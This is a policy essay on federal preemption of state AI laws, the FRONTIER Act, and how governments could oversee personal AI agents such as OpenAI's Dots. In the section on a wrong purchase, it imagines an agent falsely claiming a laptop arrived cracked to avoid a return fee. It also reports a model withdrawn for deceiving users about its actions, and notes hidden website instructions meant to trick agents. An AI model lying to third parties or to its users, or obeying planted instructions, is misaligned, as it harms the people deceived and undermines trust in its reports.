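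These laws are modest by design. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while those that resembled existing industry practice had passed. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. During the debate over that bill, a Lawfare article argued that Congress should preempt state rules on model development because one state's rule is likely to affect development nationwide. This spillover argument is stronger for models than for cars, because a model has no local version unless the company makes one.

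The complaint about conflicting state rules is weaker here, because a company can satisfy three nearly identical laws with much the same documents. A better argument for federal rules, made by Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, is that states lack the means to enforce demanding ones. He says that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a bare-bones plan, and that the state has no realistic way to make the company disclose more. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their own auditors under vague standards, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency with the power to write detailed rules could set minimum standards for the plans and the auditors.

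### The Great American AI Act draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would create such federal rules. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could help enforce these duties. In exchange, the bill would override some state laws for three years.

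Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) bars states and cities from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does to a model "prior to its deployment", including choosing training objectives, training the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deployment means making a model available for use, copying or combination with other software. The section preserves state laws on "activities occurring upon or after the deployment of an artificial intelligence model", including laws on offering or using any product that contains one. It also preserves generally applicable laws and common-law lawsuits.

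*Frequently Asked Questions*, from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, listed state laws that the federal bill would override. It described the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", because the bill would adopt similar duties nationwide. California would also lose AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The bill would replace the watermarking duty with voluntary standards only. The office said state laws on deployment, civil rights, workplaces, copyright, child sexual abuse material and consumer privacy would remain in force.

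Bullock thought the clause would reach much further. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so it is unclear how a court would read it. He expected courts to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording. His main precedent was *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). A federal statute barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that it was regulating sales. The Supreme Court struck the ban down because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses. California's later rule on cages survived in *Ross*, but the producers in that case had no federal preemption clause to rely on.

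Bullock argues by the same reasoning that a state law is probably invalid if companies can realistically comply only by changing how they develop models, even if the law is written to regulate deployment.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, accuses Bullock of repeatedly leaving out the word "model". The federal draft defines a model narrowly, as the set of numerical values that training produces. Only a few companies make the most advanced models, while a very large number build products on them. State laws often call these product builders "developers", but the federal draft mostly treats their work as deployment. The critic therefore thinks that even if courts use Bullock's practical test, few state laws would fail it.

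The table compares the two readings with the list from Trahan's office.

| State law | Trahan's office | Bullock | His critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Replaced by federal rules | Preempted | Preempted |
| California AB 2013, on training data | Preempted | Preempted | Probably preempted in part |
| California SB 942, on watermarks | Preempted in part | Not discussed | Not discussed |
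| Texas ban on developing AI meant to produce child sexual abuse material | Not listed | Preempted | Survives |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Not listed | Preempted | Mostly survives |
| Idaho's child-safety rules for chatbots | Not listed | Uncertain | Survives |

The critic has the better reading of most of these laws. The Texas attorney general, for instance, cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so it is hard to describe the state's act as a rule about development. Idaho's law applies to companies that offer chatbots to the public, and they can comply through filters, account settings and parental controls.

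But the sponsors' own list gives Bullock some support. The watermarking law applies to companies with more than a million monthly users and concerns what their systems produce in use. That looks like a rule about deployment, yet Trahan's office counted part of it as a rule about developing models, and a court might do the same. Bullock suggested that the sponsors clarify the clause, and predicted that most AI safety groups would drop their opposition if it clearly covered only the frontier laws.

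He was more concerned about laws that states have not yet written. Congress has been much slower than the states to pass AI laws, so a three-year ban could leave the country with rules designed for the models of 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported similar opposition from Brendan Steinhauser, the leader of a safety group, who said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported resistance from the other side, noting that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies.

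### A rule that an agent must refuse

The draft's line is clear for some ways of writing a rule about refusals but not for others. If a state wanted AI agents to refuse any request to track down a private person's home address and daily movements, it could write the rule in at least three ways.

The state could prohibit companies from offering an agent that carries out such requests. The draft expressly preserves rules about offering a product. A company could comply by filtering out such requests or cutting off the agent's access to address databases, without changing the model. The critic lists refusal policies and filters among the ways to comply outside the model, so this version would probably survive.

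The state could instead order developers to train their models to refuse. That requirement would almost certainly be invalid, because choosing training objectives counts as development under the draft.

The state could also forbid the release of any model that had not passed a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The law would aim to protect people from deployed agents, but the draft also treats deciding whether a model is safe enough to release as development, so the state would probably lose. It could punish a company whose agent helped a stalker, but it could not require the company to prove beforehand that the agent would refuse.

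The first version becomes harder to classify if the state demands near-perfect refusals. A stalker could split the request into steps that each look harmless, and a filter that checks one step at a time might miss the pattern. If companies could meet the standard only by retraining the model, the rule would count as one about development on Bullock's reading. The critic doubts that a court would say such a rule "specifically" regulates development. On Bullock's reading, the rule's classification could also change as technology improves, because a better filter would let companies comply without retraining.

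The effect of a refusal rule also depends on which company it applies to. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and cannot control which filters other people add or remove. A refusal rule might work as an order about training for these developers, but it is an ordinary product rule when it applies to a business that runs the downloaded model as a service.

The draft preserves common-law remedies, so a victim could still sue a developer for training its model carelessly. A jury could then penalize a training decision that the state legislature would not be allowed to regulate.

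### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Eight days after the draft appeared, the federal government stopped the deployment of two models without an AI licensing statute. In April, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong abilities in cyberattack and defense. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Export rules can treat access by a foreign national as an export even within the United States. Bullock explains that Anthropic in practice had to withdraw the model from everyone, because a service open to the public cannot easily check every user's nationality.

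Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Days before the Obernolte and Trahan draft appeared in June, President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary program in which companies would show the government their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but OpenAI also limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published on the legal site Lawfare, concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

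The Commerce Department had thus exercised a national veto. The order may have been justified, which Bullock says depends on how serious the underlying security weakness was. But he objects to the method, because Congress had not written the export laws with AI models in mind and Anthropic received no due process. California's freeway order against Waymo was also sudden, but it rested on rules that define the grounds for an immediate restriction and entitle the company to a prompt hearing.

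The division between development and deployment has so far been proposed only as a limit on the states. In this episode, the federal government took direct control of deployment when it saw a threat to national security.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with two more sponsors from each party. Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". More than 200 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the June draft's preemption clause, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill.

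The new clause no longer mentions development in general. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the clause would bar states and cities from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency, independent audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risks from frontier models. States could still regulate the businesses and people that deploy and use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. A state rule requiring agents to refuse certain requests would therefore be much safer from preemption under this bill, unless a court decided that it fell within one of the three barred areas.

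The clause's bar on "new substantive obligations" could still cause trouble because "new" is ambiguous. If it means later than the federal act, the frontier laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed would remain in force, even though the summary lists them among the clause's targets. If it means additional to the federal duties, the clause would override those laws.

Bullock, who had called the June draft worse than nothing as written, praised the revision as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Other groups still objected to its timing. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that preemption would begin at once, while the federal system of auditors would take years to build. The three-year limit had also disappeared. In *What They're Saying*,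 a collection of reactions from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a research institute on AI auditing similarly asked that state laws remain until their federal replacements are ready. Safety groups made the same objection to the 2026 bill on self-driving cars. In both cases, Congress could solve the problem simply by making preemption start on the day the federal rules take effect.

The bill could also leave gaps that states could not fill. Only "very large" developers would need a licensed organization to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. To count as very large, a company must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. As King notes, a company could spend far more than that on research before it sold anything, and still be exempt. The preemption clause appears to cover AI developers generally, so a state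 might be unable to require such a company to have its safety measures reviewed.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would replace improvised federal action with a formal power. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and reach a decision within 30 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made new ones.

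These are better safeguards than Anthropic had in June, but they are limited. A company generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order followed. According to the summary from Trahan's office, the procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could still try to use export controls by citing another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

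### From a ceiling to a floor

The July bill would have made the federal standard the maximum that states could require in the three subjects it covered. On November 19, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal standard a minimum. State laws that protect people more than the federal bill would stand, and the bill would override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast.

A federal floor would remove the main objection from states and safety groups, but someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Suppose federal law gave companies three days to report a wide range of incidents, and a state gave them one day to report a narrower range. A court might reach different results depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or one requirement at a time. The simplest solution would be to let states add duties without excusing companies from any federal ones.

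A floor would also give up much of the uniformity that companies want. Companies offer similar models nationwide, so the strictest large state could set the standard for everyone, as California briefly did for Waymo's freeway service. The effect would depend on the rule. An extra safety report required by California could help people in every state with little added burden, while a badly designed test could delay a useful model for all of them.

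The November elections made a federal floor more likely to pass the House. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, showed the bill referred to two House committees and still pending. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Trahan will then be in the majority, but she may find it harder to keep Republican support. Obernolte had sought preemption of state AI laws for months before she joined him, and a floor would preempt much less than he wanted.

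President Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override his veto. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but noted the same obstacle. In March the White House asked for a single standard that would burden companies as little as possible, which is nearly the opposite of a federal minimum that lets California demand more.

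## A personal AI agent: what each level of government can do about it today

Companies are already selling AI agents that can spend their users' money, while Congress debates future AI laws. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on September 29, 2026, and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on December 2. No federal, state or city agency licenses such products. If a Dot makes a mistake, governments must rely mostly on laws written for credit cards, contracts and false advertising.

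### What a Dot can do

*Introducing dots* describes OpenAI's Dots as "always-on agents". Each Dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, so it keeps working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton tested a Dot that answered a bookkeeper's questions and turned down a radio show because it clashed with his schedule.

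Users decide what their Dot may do without asking. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts.

Purchases go through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI added in November for some American users. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the store sees the real one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*).

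Signing in to a website requires less supervision. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves the login once, and the Dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Websites can contain hidden instructions meant to trick an agent. OpenAI says its protections reduce that risk but do not remove it.

### A wrong purchase and a false email

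Suppose a user asks her Dot to buy a laptop for her son's engineering course. The Dot chooses a $900 model that cannot run the course's software, and she approves the order without noticing. The store charges a 15 percent fee, or $135, to take back a working laptop. She tells her Dot, which she has allowed to email stores on its own, to arrange a return. It falsely tells the store that the screen arrived cracked, and the store believes the email and waives the fee.

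This example is invented, but a Dot can start a refund request once the user approves, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. False statements are also a known problem. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI said it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. Dots use the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI considers much better behaved.

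The table shows what each level of government can do about such an agent under existing law.

| | Set conditions before launch? | Demand records? | Order a stop? | Impose liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | No general license; companies may show top models to the government voluntarily | Yes, through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Yes, usually through a court; faster under export controls, for national security | Yes, for deceptive or unfair practices; card rules also protect buyers |
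| State | Yes, by passing a law, but few existing laws cover a shopping agent | Yes, through the attorney general | Yes, usually through a court | Yes, through state penalties and private lawsuits |
| City | Only for its own purchases and staff, and for some local businesses | From its contractors and the businesses it regulates | Its own use at once; residents' use only where state law lets the city sue | Fines on local businesses; in some states, lawsuits under state law |

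### Who pays

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card charges to $50. But this user approved the charge, and a record proves it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says buyers keep their card's protections for "eligible disputes", such as those over defective items. The laptop is not defective, so she probably has to rely on the store's return policy.

The approval screen may not last. OpenAI expects users eventually to let agents buy things without approving each purchase, within limits on spending, categories or time. If an agent bought the wrong thing within those limits, the user would still struggle to call the charge unauthorized, because she gave the agent permission to buy.

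State contract law also favors the store. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that lets "electronic agents" form binding contracts even if no person reviews what they do. The act lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with somebody else's program, such as ordering ten items instead of one on a website that offers no chance to correct the mistake. That rule generally does not cover mistakes made by the buyer's own program.

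The store lost $135 because of a false email, and the user is probably responsible for messages her software sends in her name. But she did not know the email was false, which makes fraud hard to prove. The store could try to sue OpenAI for negligence, but many courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses when the parties have no contract with each other. In any case, few businesses would hire a lawyer over $135.

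Since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself against liability in California by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case, including the company's fault if the claim is for negligence.

### Investigations and orders to stop

The FTC can demand internal records before it sues anyone. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It could ask similar questions about agents.

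Winning a case is harder. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. OpenAI could argue that the user would have avoided the loss by reading the approval screen more carefully. The FTC's case would be stronger if OpenAI had made false claims about its agent. In 2024 the FTC brought such a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, many of them long before the settlement.

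A court can stop a harmful practice within days, but the FTC first has to collect enough evidence to persuade a judge. The federal government acted faster in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Those controls are meant for threats to national security and would not suit a case like a false email about a laptop.

State attorneys general have similar powers to investigate and sue under state consumer protection laws. States can also regulate particular uses of AI. Illinois bars companies from offering AI therapy, and California requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts. Neither law would cover the laptop. About twenty states have broad privacy laws that let people obtain the data a company holds about them, which could help the user find out what her Dot wrote.

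A city has full control only over its own use of agents. It could forbid its staff to use Dots, or buy only agents that log every action. To exercise that control, it has to know what its departments use. City & State (2026) reports that a state audit examined New York City's reliance on its agencies to report their own AI tools.

Some cities can do more because their state lets them enforce state laws. In California, the city attorneys of the largest cities can sue businesses for unfair or illegal practices and ask a court to stop them. San Francisco used this power in 2024 to sue websites that made fake nude images of real people with AI. It could in principle also sue OpenAI, which is headquartered there, but the state could withdraw the power.

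### What became of Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's original AI Act would have required businesses that deploy AI, as well as developers, to work to prevent discrimination. The act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. On April 27, a federal court temporarily blocked the state from enforcing it, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). The governor signed a replacement law less than three weeks later.

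Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and focuses on notices, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). It also voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). That should make it harder for software vendors to shift all their liability to customers, or for customers to shift all of theirs to vendors.

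The law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the law will apply to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

A personal agent could fall under this law because of how someone uses it. If a Denver landlord relied on a Dot's ranking of rental applicants, the landlord would probably have to give the applicants notice and a way to seek human review of a rejection. The law would not protect the mother buying a laptop, because choosing a product for her is not a decision about her access to housing, work or credit.

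### New York City's rule on hiring software

New York City has gone further than Colorado in regulating software used for hiring and promotion. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in these decisions. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

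The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If the tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 0.8 times the men's (0.40 ÷ 0.50). Federal officials treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but does not forbid tools with a low one.

Few employers have published audits or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year for *Auditing the Audits* (2025) and found 116 audits, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. More than 98 percent of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry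 report they cite, although not all of that software makes the kind of judgment the law covers.

These numbers do not show that most employers are breaking the law, because employers largely decide whether it applies to them. The city counts a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could use identical software, and only one might need an audit. Wright's team therefore could not tell whether an employer with no report was ignoring the law, had no such tool, or had decided that its tool did not count. Colorado's "materially influence" test may leave companies a similar choice.

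The published results are weak evidence that the tools are fair, even though 96 percent of the 386 ratios that Wright's team collected were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them. Gerchick and colleagues also found that many audits lacked information on applicants' race or sex, and that the missing data could hide ratios below 0.8.

The city did little to look for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller published a review of the law's first two years. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

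The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Applicants often have no way to know that software screened them. Complaining was also difficult, as only three of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's help line reached the right department. In one case, the city told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

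The department replied that it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations, such as training staff better and consulting the city's technology experts. But it declined to make what was probably the most important change, creating a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. Wright's team thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors disagreed.

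Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, which would matter to a small employer if the city imposed them. The law is also a useful model because it regulates software through the local businesses that use it. New York City has little authority over a software company in another state, but it can tell a Manhattan employer not to use an unaudited tool. An employer that let a Dot decide which applicants to interview would probably need an audit. Other cities may be unable to copy this approach. Texas, for example, passed a law in 2023 that broadly restricts local rules on employment and business.

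### Harms that no level can stop quickly

A regulator could act quickly against an agent that was emptying thousands of bank accounts, because victims and banks would report it and a judge would see the urgency. Small losses and false statements are much harder to detect. Suppose Dots send five million emails a day and a software update puts a damaging false statement in one of every 10,000. That would be 500 false emails a day, or an average of ten per state. Most recipients would not know that the email was false or that software had written it, so an attorney general might receive no complaints.

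Austin's school district had cameras on its buses, so it could prove that Waymo's cars were passing them. The evidence of what a Dot did is mostly in its user's accounts and on OpenAI's computers. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report serious safety incidents, but those laws are about catastrophic risks and would not cover a false email about a laptop.

Private companies can stop an agent much faster than any government. OpenAI can correct its software or switch off a feature, and a user can withdraw a Dot's access. Businesses can also refuse to deal with agents. United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site, as Constantin reports. The banks JPMorgan and Schwab block them too. These companies may have commercial reasons for wanting customers to visit their sites themselves, and their blocks also stop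 agents that work well.

People who receive an agent's messages have less protection. If a Dot wrongly told a landlord that its user no longer wanted an apartment, the landlord could rent it to somebody else within the hour. The user could correct the error once she noticed it, but neither OpenAI nor a regulator could get the apartment back.

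## What the cases predict about who will oversee AI agents

No government licenses personal AI agents such as Dots, so it is still unclear who will oversee them. The disputes over ride-hailing, drones, self-driving vehicles and AI models offer some guidance.

| Case | Who claimed power | Who has it now | Legal route | How long it took | Who could stop the service quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
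| Ride-hailing in Austin | City and state | State | State statute | 17 months after the city's rule | City at first, then the state |
| Ride-hailing in New York City | City and state | City | State law exempting the city | Exempted in 2017, when the state legalized ride-hailing elsewhere | City |
| Drones in Newton | City and federal government | Federal government, over flight | Federal court ruling | About nine months after the ordinance | FAA |
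| Robotaxis in California | San Francisco and the state | State | Existing permit laws | Seven months from the city's objection to the state's approval | State, 22 days after Cruise's crash and five days after Waymo's last cited incident |
| Robotaxis in Texas and Tennessee | Cities and states | States | State statutes | Settled in 2017, before driverless service began | The company; in Texas, also the state since May 2026 |
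| Robotaxis in New York, Boston and Washington | Companies seeking entry; state and local governments | State and local governments | Existing rules requiring a human driver | Still closed in 2026 | No driverless service to stop |
| National rules for self-driving vehicles | Congress and states | States, over operation | No new federal statute | Unresolved since 2017 | States with permit systems |
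| State AI laws | Federal government and states | Mostly states | Failed moratorium; lawsuits | Unresolved since May 2025 | Commerce Department, through export controls |

The government with formal power over a service could not always stop it quickly. Texas barred its cities from regulating robotaxis in 2017, but for almost nine years after that, companies held no state authorization that its own agencies could suspend. States have written most of the country's AI laws, but the federal Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

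Eight disputes are too few to calculate odds from, especially since several involve the same companies. But they suggest four patterns, and the history of older technologies can help test them.

### Cities usually lose power to their states

By the broadest count, 41 states had limited their cities' power over ride-hailing by January 2018. States also took over electricity regulation from cities, beginning in 1907. Bullock (2025) recounts in *AI Federalism* that cities were the main regulators in the early days of electric power, when a plant had to be within a few miles of its customers. Technical advances eventually let plants serve customers much farther away.

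New York City is the clearest exception. It already had an agency licensing cars for hire when Uber arrived, and the state chose not to curb that agency's power. No city has a comparable agency for AI agents. New York City's rule on hiring software comes closest, but it covers only that one use.

Cities also tend to keep control over what companies build on their land. Hashim (2026) reports in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that voters passed more than 30 ballot measures in November to restrict data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of the country's planned growth in data center capacity. Such bans could make agents more expensive everywhere. But a town can't keep agents out by blocking data centers, because the agents can run on computers elsewhere.

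### The federal government takes design and states keep use

Vehicle law has followed this pattern since 1966, and the White House wants something similar for AI. Its legislative framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" but would preserve states' general fraud and consumer protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

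Drones are a counterexample, because the FAA controls how they fly as well as how companies build them. Car emissions are an exception in the other direction, because California kept some power over a car's design. Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967 but let California seek permission to keep its own (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment study of earlier technologies). Manufacturers adapted to the two standards.

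According to the study, Congress has displaced state law on new technologies mainly to keep conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from imposing its preferences on the others, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. These reasons explain the exceptions better than the distinction between design and use does. A drone's flight is a use, but different flight rules in each town could cause collisions. By the same reasoning, the federal government is likely to claim control over an agent that can carry out cyberattacks, even after its developer has released it. It has much less reason to step in when an agent buys the wrong laptop.

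### Congress seldom displaces state law without a replacement

Food labels are a typical example. In the late 1980s, many states were considering their own labeling laws, and manufacturers asked Congress for a single national rule. State officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress wrote strict rules that states could enforce but not change.

The federal rules that replace state laws can also be weak. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the Vermont law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labeling rules and set a far milder standard.

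Bullock gives two counterexamples, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which removed state powers without adding new federal regulation. But both were narrow. The airline act left alone state laws on subjects such as lost luggage and airport zoning, and it came after decades of experience with air travel. The failed 2025 moratorium would have covered most AI-specific laws while the technology was still new.

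Obernolte and Trahan's proposal also gained support when they narrowed its preemption clause. The advocacy group Public Knowledge opposed their June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases.

However, this pattern describes the preemption laws Congress passes and is little help in predicting how often it passes them, because Fu and Phillips-Robins mostly studied technologies on which Congress eventually acted. Congress has still not passed a broad consumer privacy law, although Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, counts at least nineteen states that have done so since 2018. Most of those state laws also regulate automated decisions. Congress's record on self-driving cars is similar.

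Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to act after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they become entrenched. In September 2025 they saw no such conflict over AI, though Colorado came closest to being an outlier. Colorado has since replaced its law, so the argument for federal action based on conflicting state laws has weakened, but the national security argument has grown stronger.

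### A large state's order can become national practice

Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in every state after California's order, as Cruise had stopped its whole driverless service three years earlier. Kohler calls California's wider influence on national standards the "California Effect". According to an analysis on JD Supra, many people see the state's frontier law, SB 53, as a "de facto standard-setter".

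Whether a local rule spreads depends largely on how much it costs a company to treat one place differently. Uber had its drivers fingerprinted in Houston but refused to in Austin. It also did not adopt New York City's minimum driver pay everywhere.

Suppose a company earns *R* a year from a product, a share *s* of it in the strict state, and the state's rule costs a fraction *c* of revenue wherever the company applies it. Running a separate version for that state costs *F* a year. If the company stays in the state, it saves money by applying the rule everywhere when

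*c*(1 − *s*)*R* < *F*

In a hypothetical case, a company has $1 billion in revenue, 12 percent of it in California, and a California rule costs 1 percent of revenue wherever the company follows it. Following the rule in the other states too would cost another $8.8 million. The company would do so if a separate version for those states cost $20 million, but not if it cost $2 million. Legal risk can also change the decision, as it may have done for Waymo.

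### Self-driving policy as a model for AI

Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues argue in *The Future of AI Is in the States* that state experiments will largely shape American AI policy, and use self-driving vehicles as their main example. They sorted state self-driving laws passed from 2010 to 2023 into six subjects, including insurance, testing and the privacy of vehicle data. Only California had laws on all six, and only five states had any on data privacy.

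Companies can respond to differing rules by offering less, adapting to each place, lobbying a higher government to override the local rules, or starting where the rules are favorable and pressing other places to follow. Uber lobbied state legislatures to override city rules. Waymo opened first in Phoenix and has since sought changes to the law in New York.

The article makes a good case that states will act first. It is less convincing about how much they will learn from each other about agents, because false emails sent by agents are much harder to count than incidents of vehicles passing school buses.

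### An agent has no street, depot or permit

A robotaxi needs roads, a depot and, in California, two permits, and each of these gives some government a way to control it. An AI agent needs none of them. Suppose a woman in Ohio uses an agent that a California company runs on computers in Virginia, and it sends an email containing false information to a shop in Texas. All four states have some connection to the email, but no official in any of them would see anything happen. Ohio and Texas might both try to apply their consumer laws.

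Many companies can also build agents on the same model, so a fault in the model may appear in all of their products at once. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, the order did not apply to any other company's cars. An order to withdraw a shared model would affect every company using it and stop the safe uses along with the dangerous ones. Acting too hastily or too slowly is therefore more harmful than in Waymo's case.

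Online gambling shows that a digital service can follow state borders. Sports betting is legal in some states but not in others, so betting apps check a phone's location before accepting a wager. An AI company could use the same method to block agents from making purchases in one state. Location is much easier to check than nationality, which Anthropic could not readily check for every user in June.

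Gambling is an easier case, though, because the law mainly protects the person holding the phone. If Texas wanted to protect its shops from false emails, switching off agents for Texans would do little, because users in other states could still have their agents email those shops. The company would have to change how its agents treat recipients in Texas, but an agent often can't determine where a recipient is.

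The effect of a state's rule also depends on which part of the agent it tries to change. A company can add an approval screen or block a feature for one state's users, because these belong to the software around the model. Training a separate model for one state would be far more expensive, so a rule about training would in effect apply nationwide. If people have downloaded a model to their own computers, its developer cannot switch it off anywhere.

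These differences affect all four patterns:

- Cities have less power to lose, because an agent never blocks a bus lane. They can still control their own purchases and, where the state allows it, how local businesses use agents.
- The division between design and use becomes more practical for ordinary consumer rules. States can regulate the features that companies are able to vary by location, while rules on training affect everyone.
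- Congress may feel less pressure to override state rules on use. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that federal laws tend to pass when an industry fears many state rules more than one federal rule, and a company that can comply by changing a setting has less to fear.
- A large state's rules will spread unevenly. A California rule on approving purchases might stay in California, but a rule on how companies train models would probably reach every state.

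### Three forecasts for the end of 2028

The percentages below are rough judgments. Predictions about new technology can be badly wrong. Mallinson and colleagues repeated a prediction that 3.5 million self-driving vehicles would be on American roads by 2025, but Waymo's driverless fleet had only about 4,500 vehicles in November 2026.

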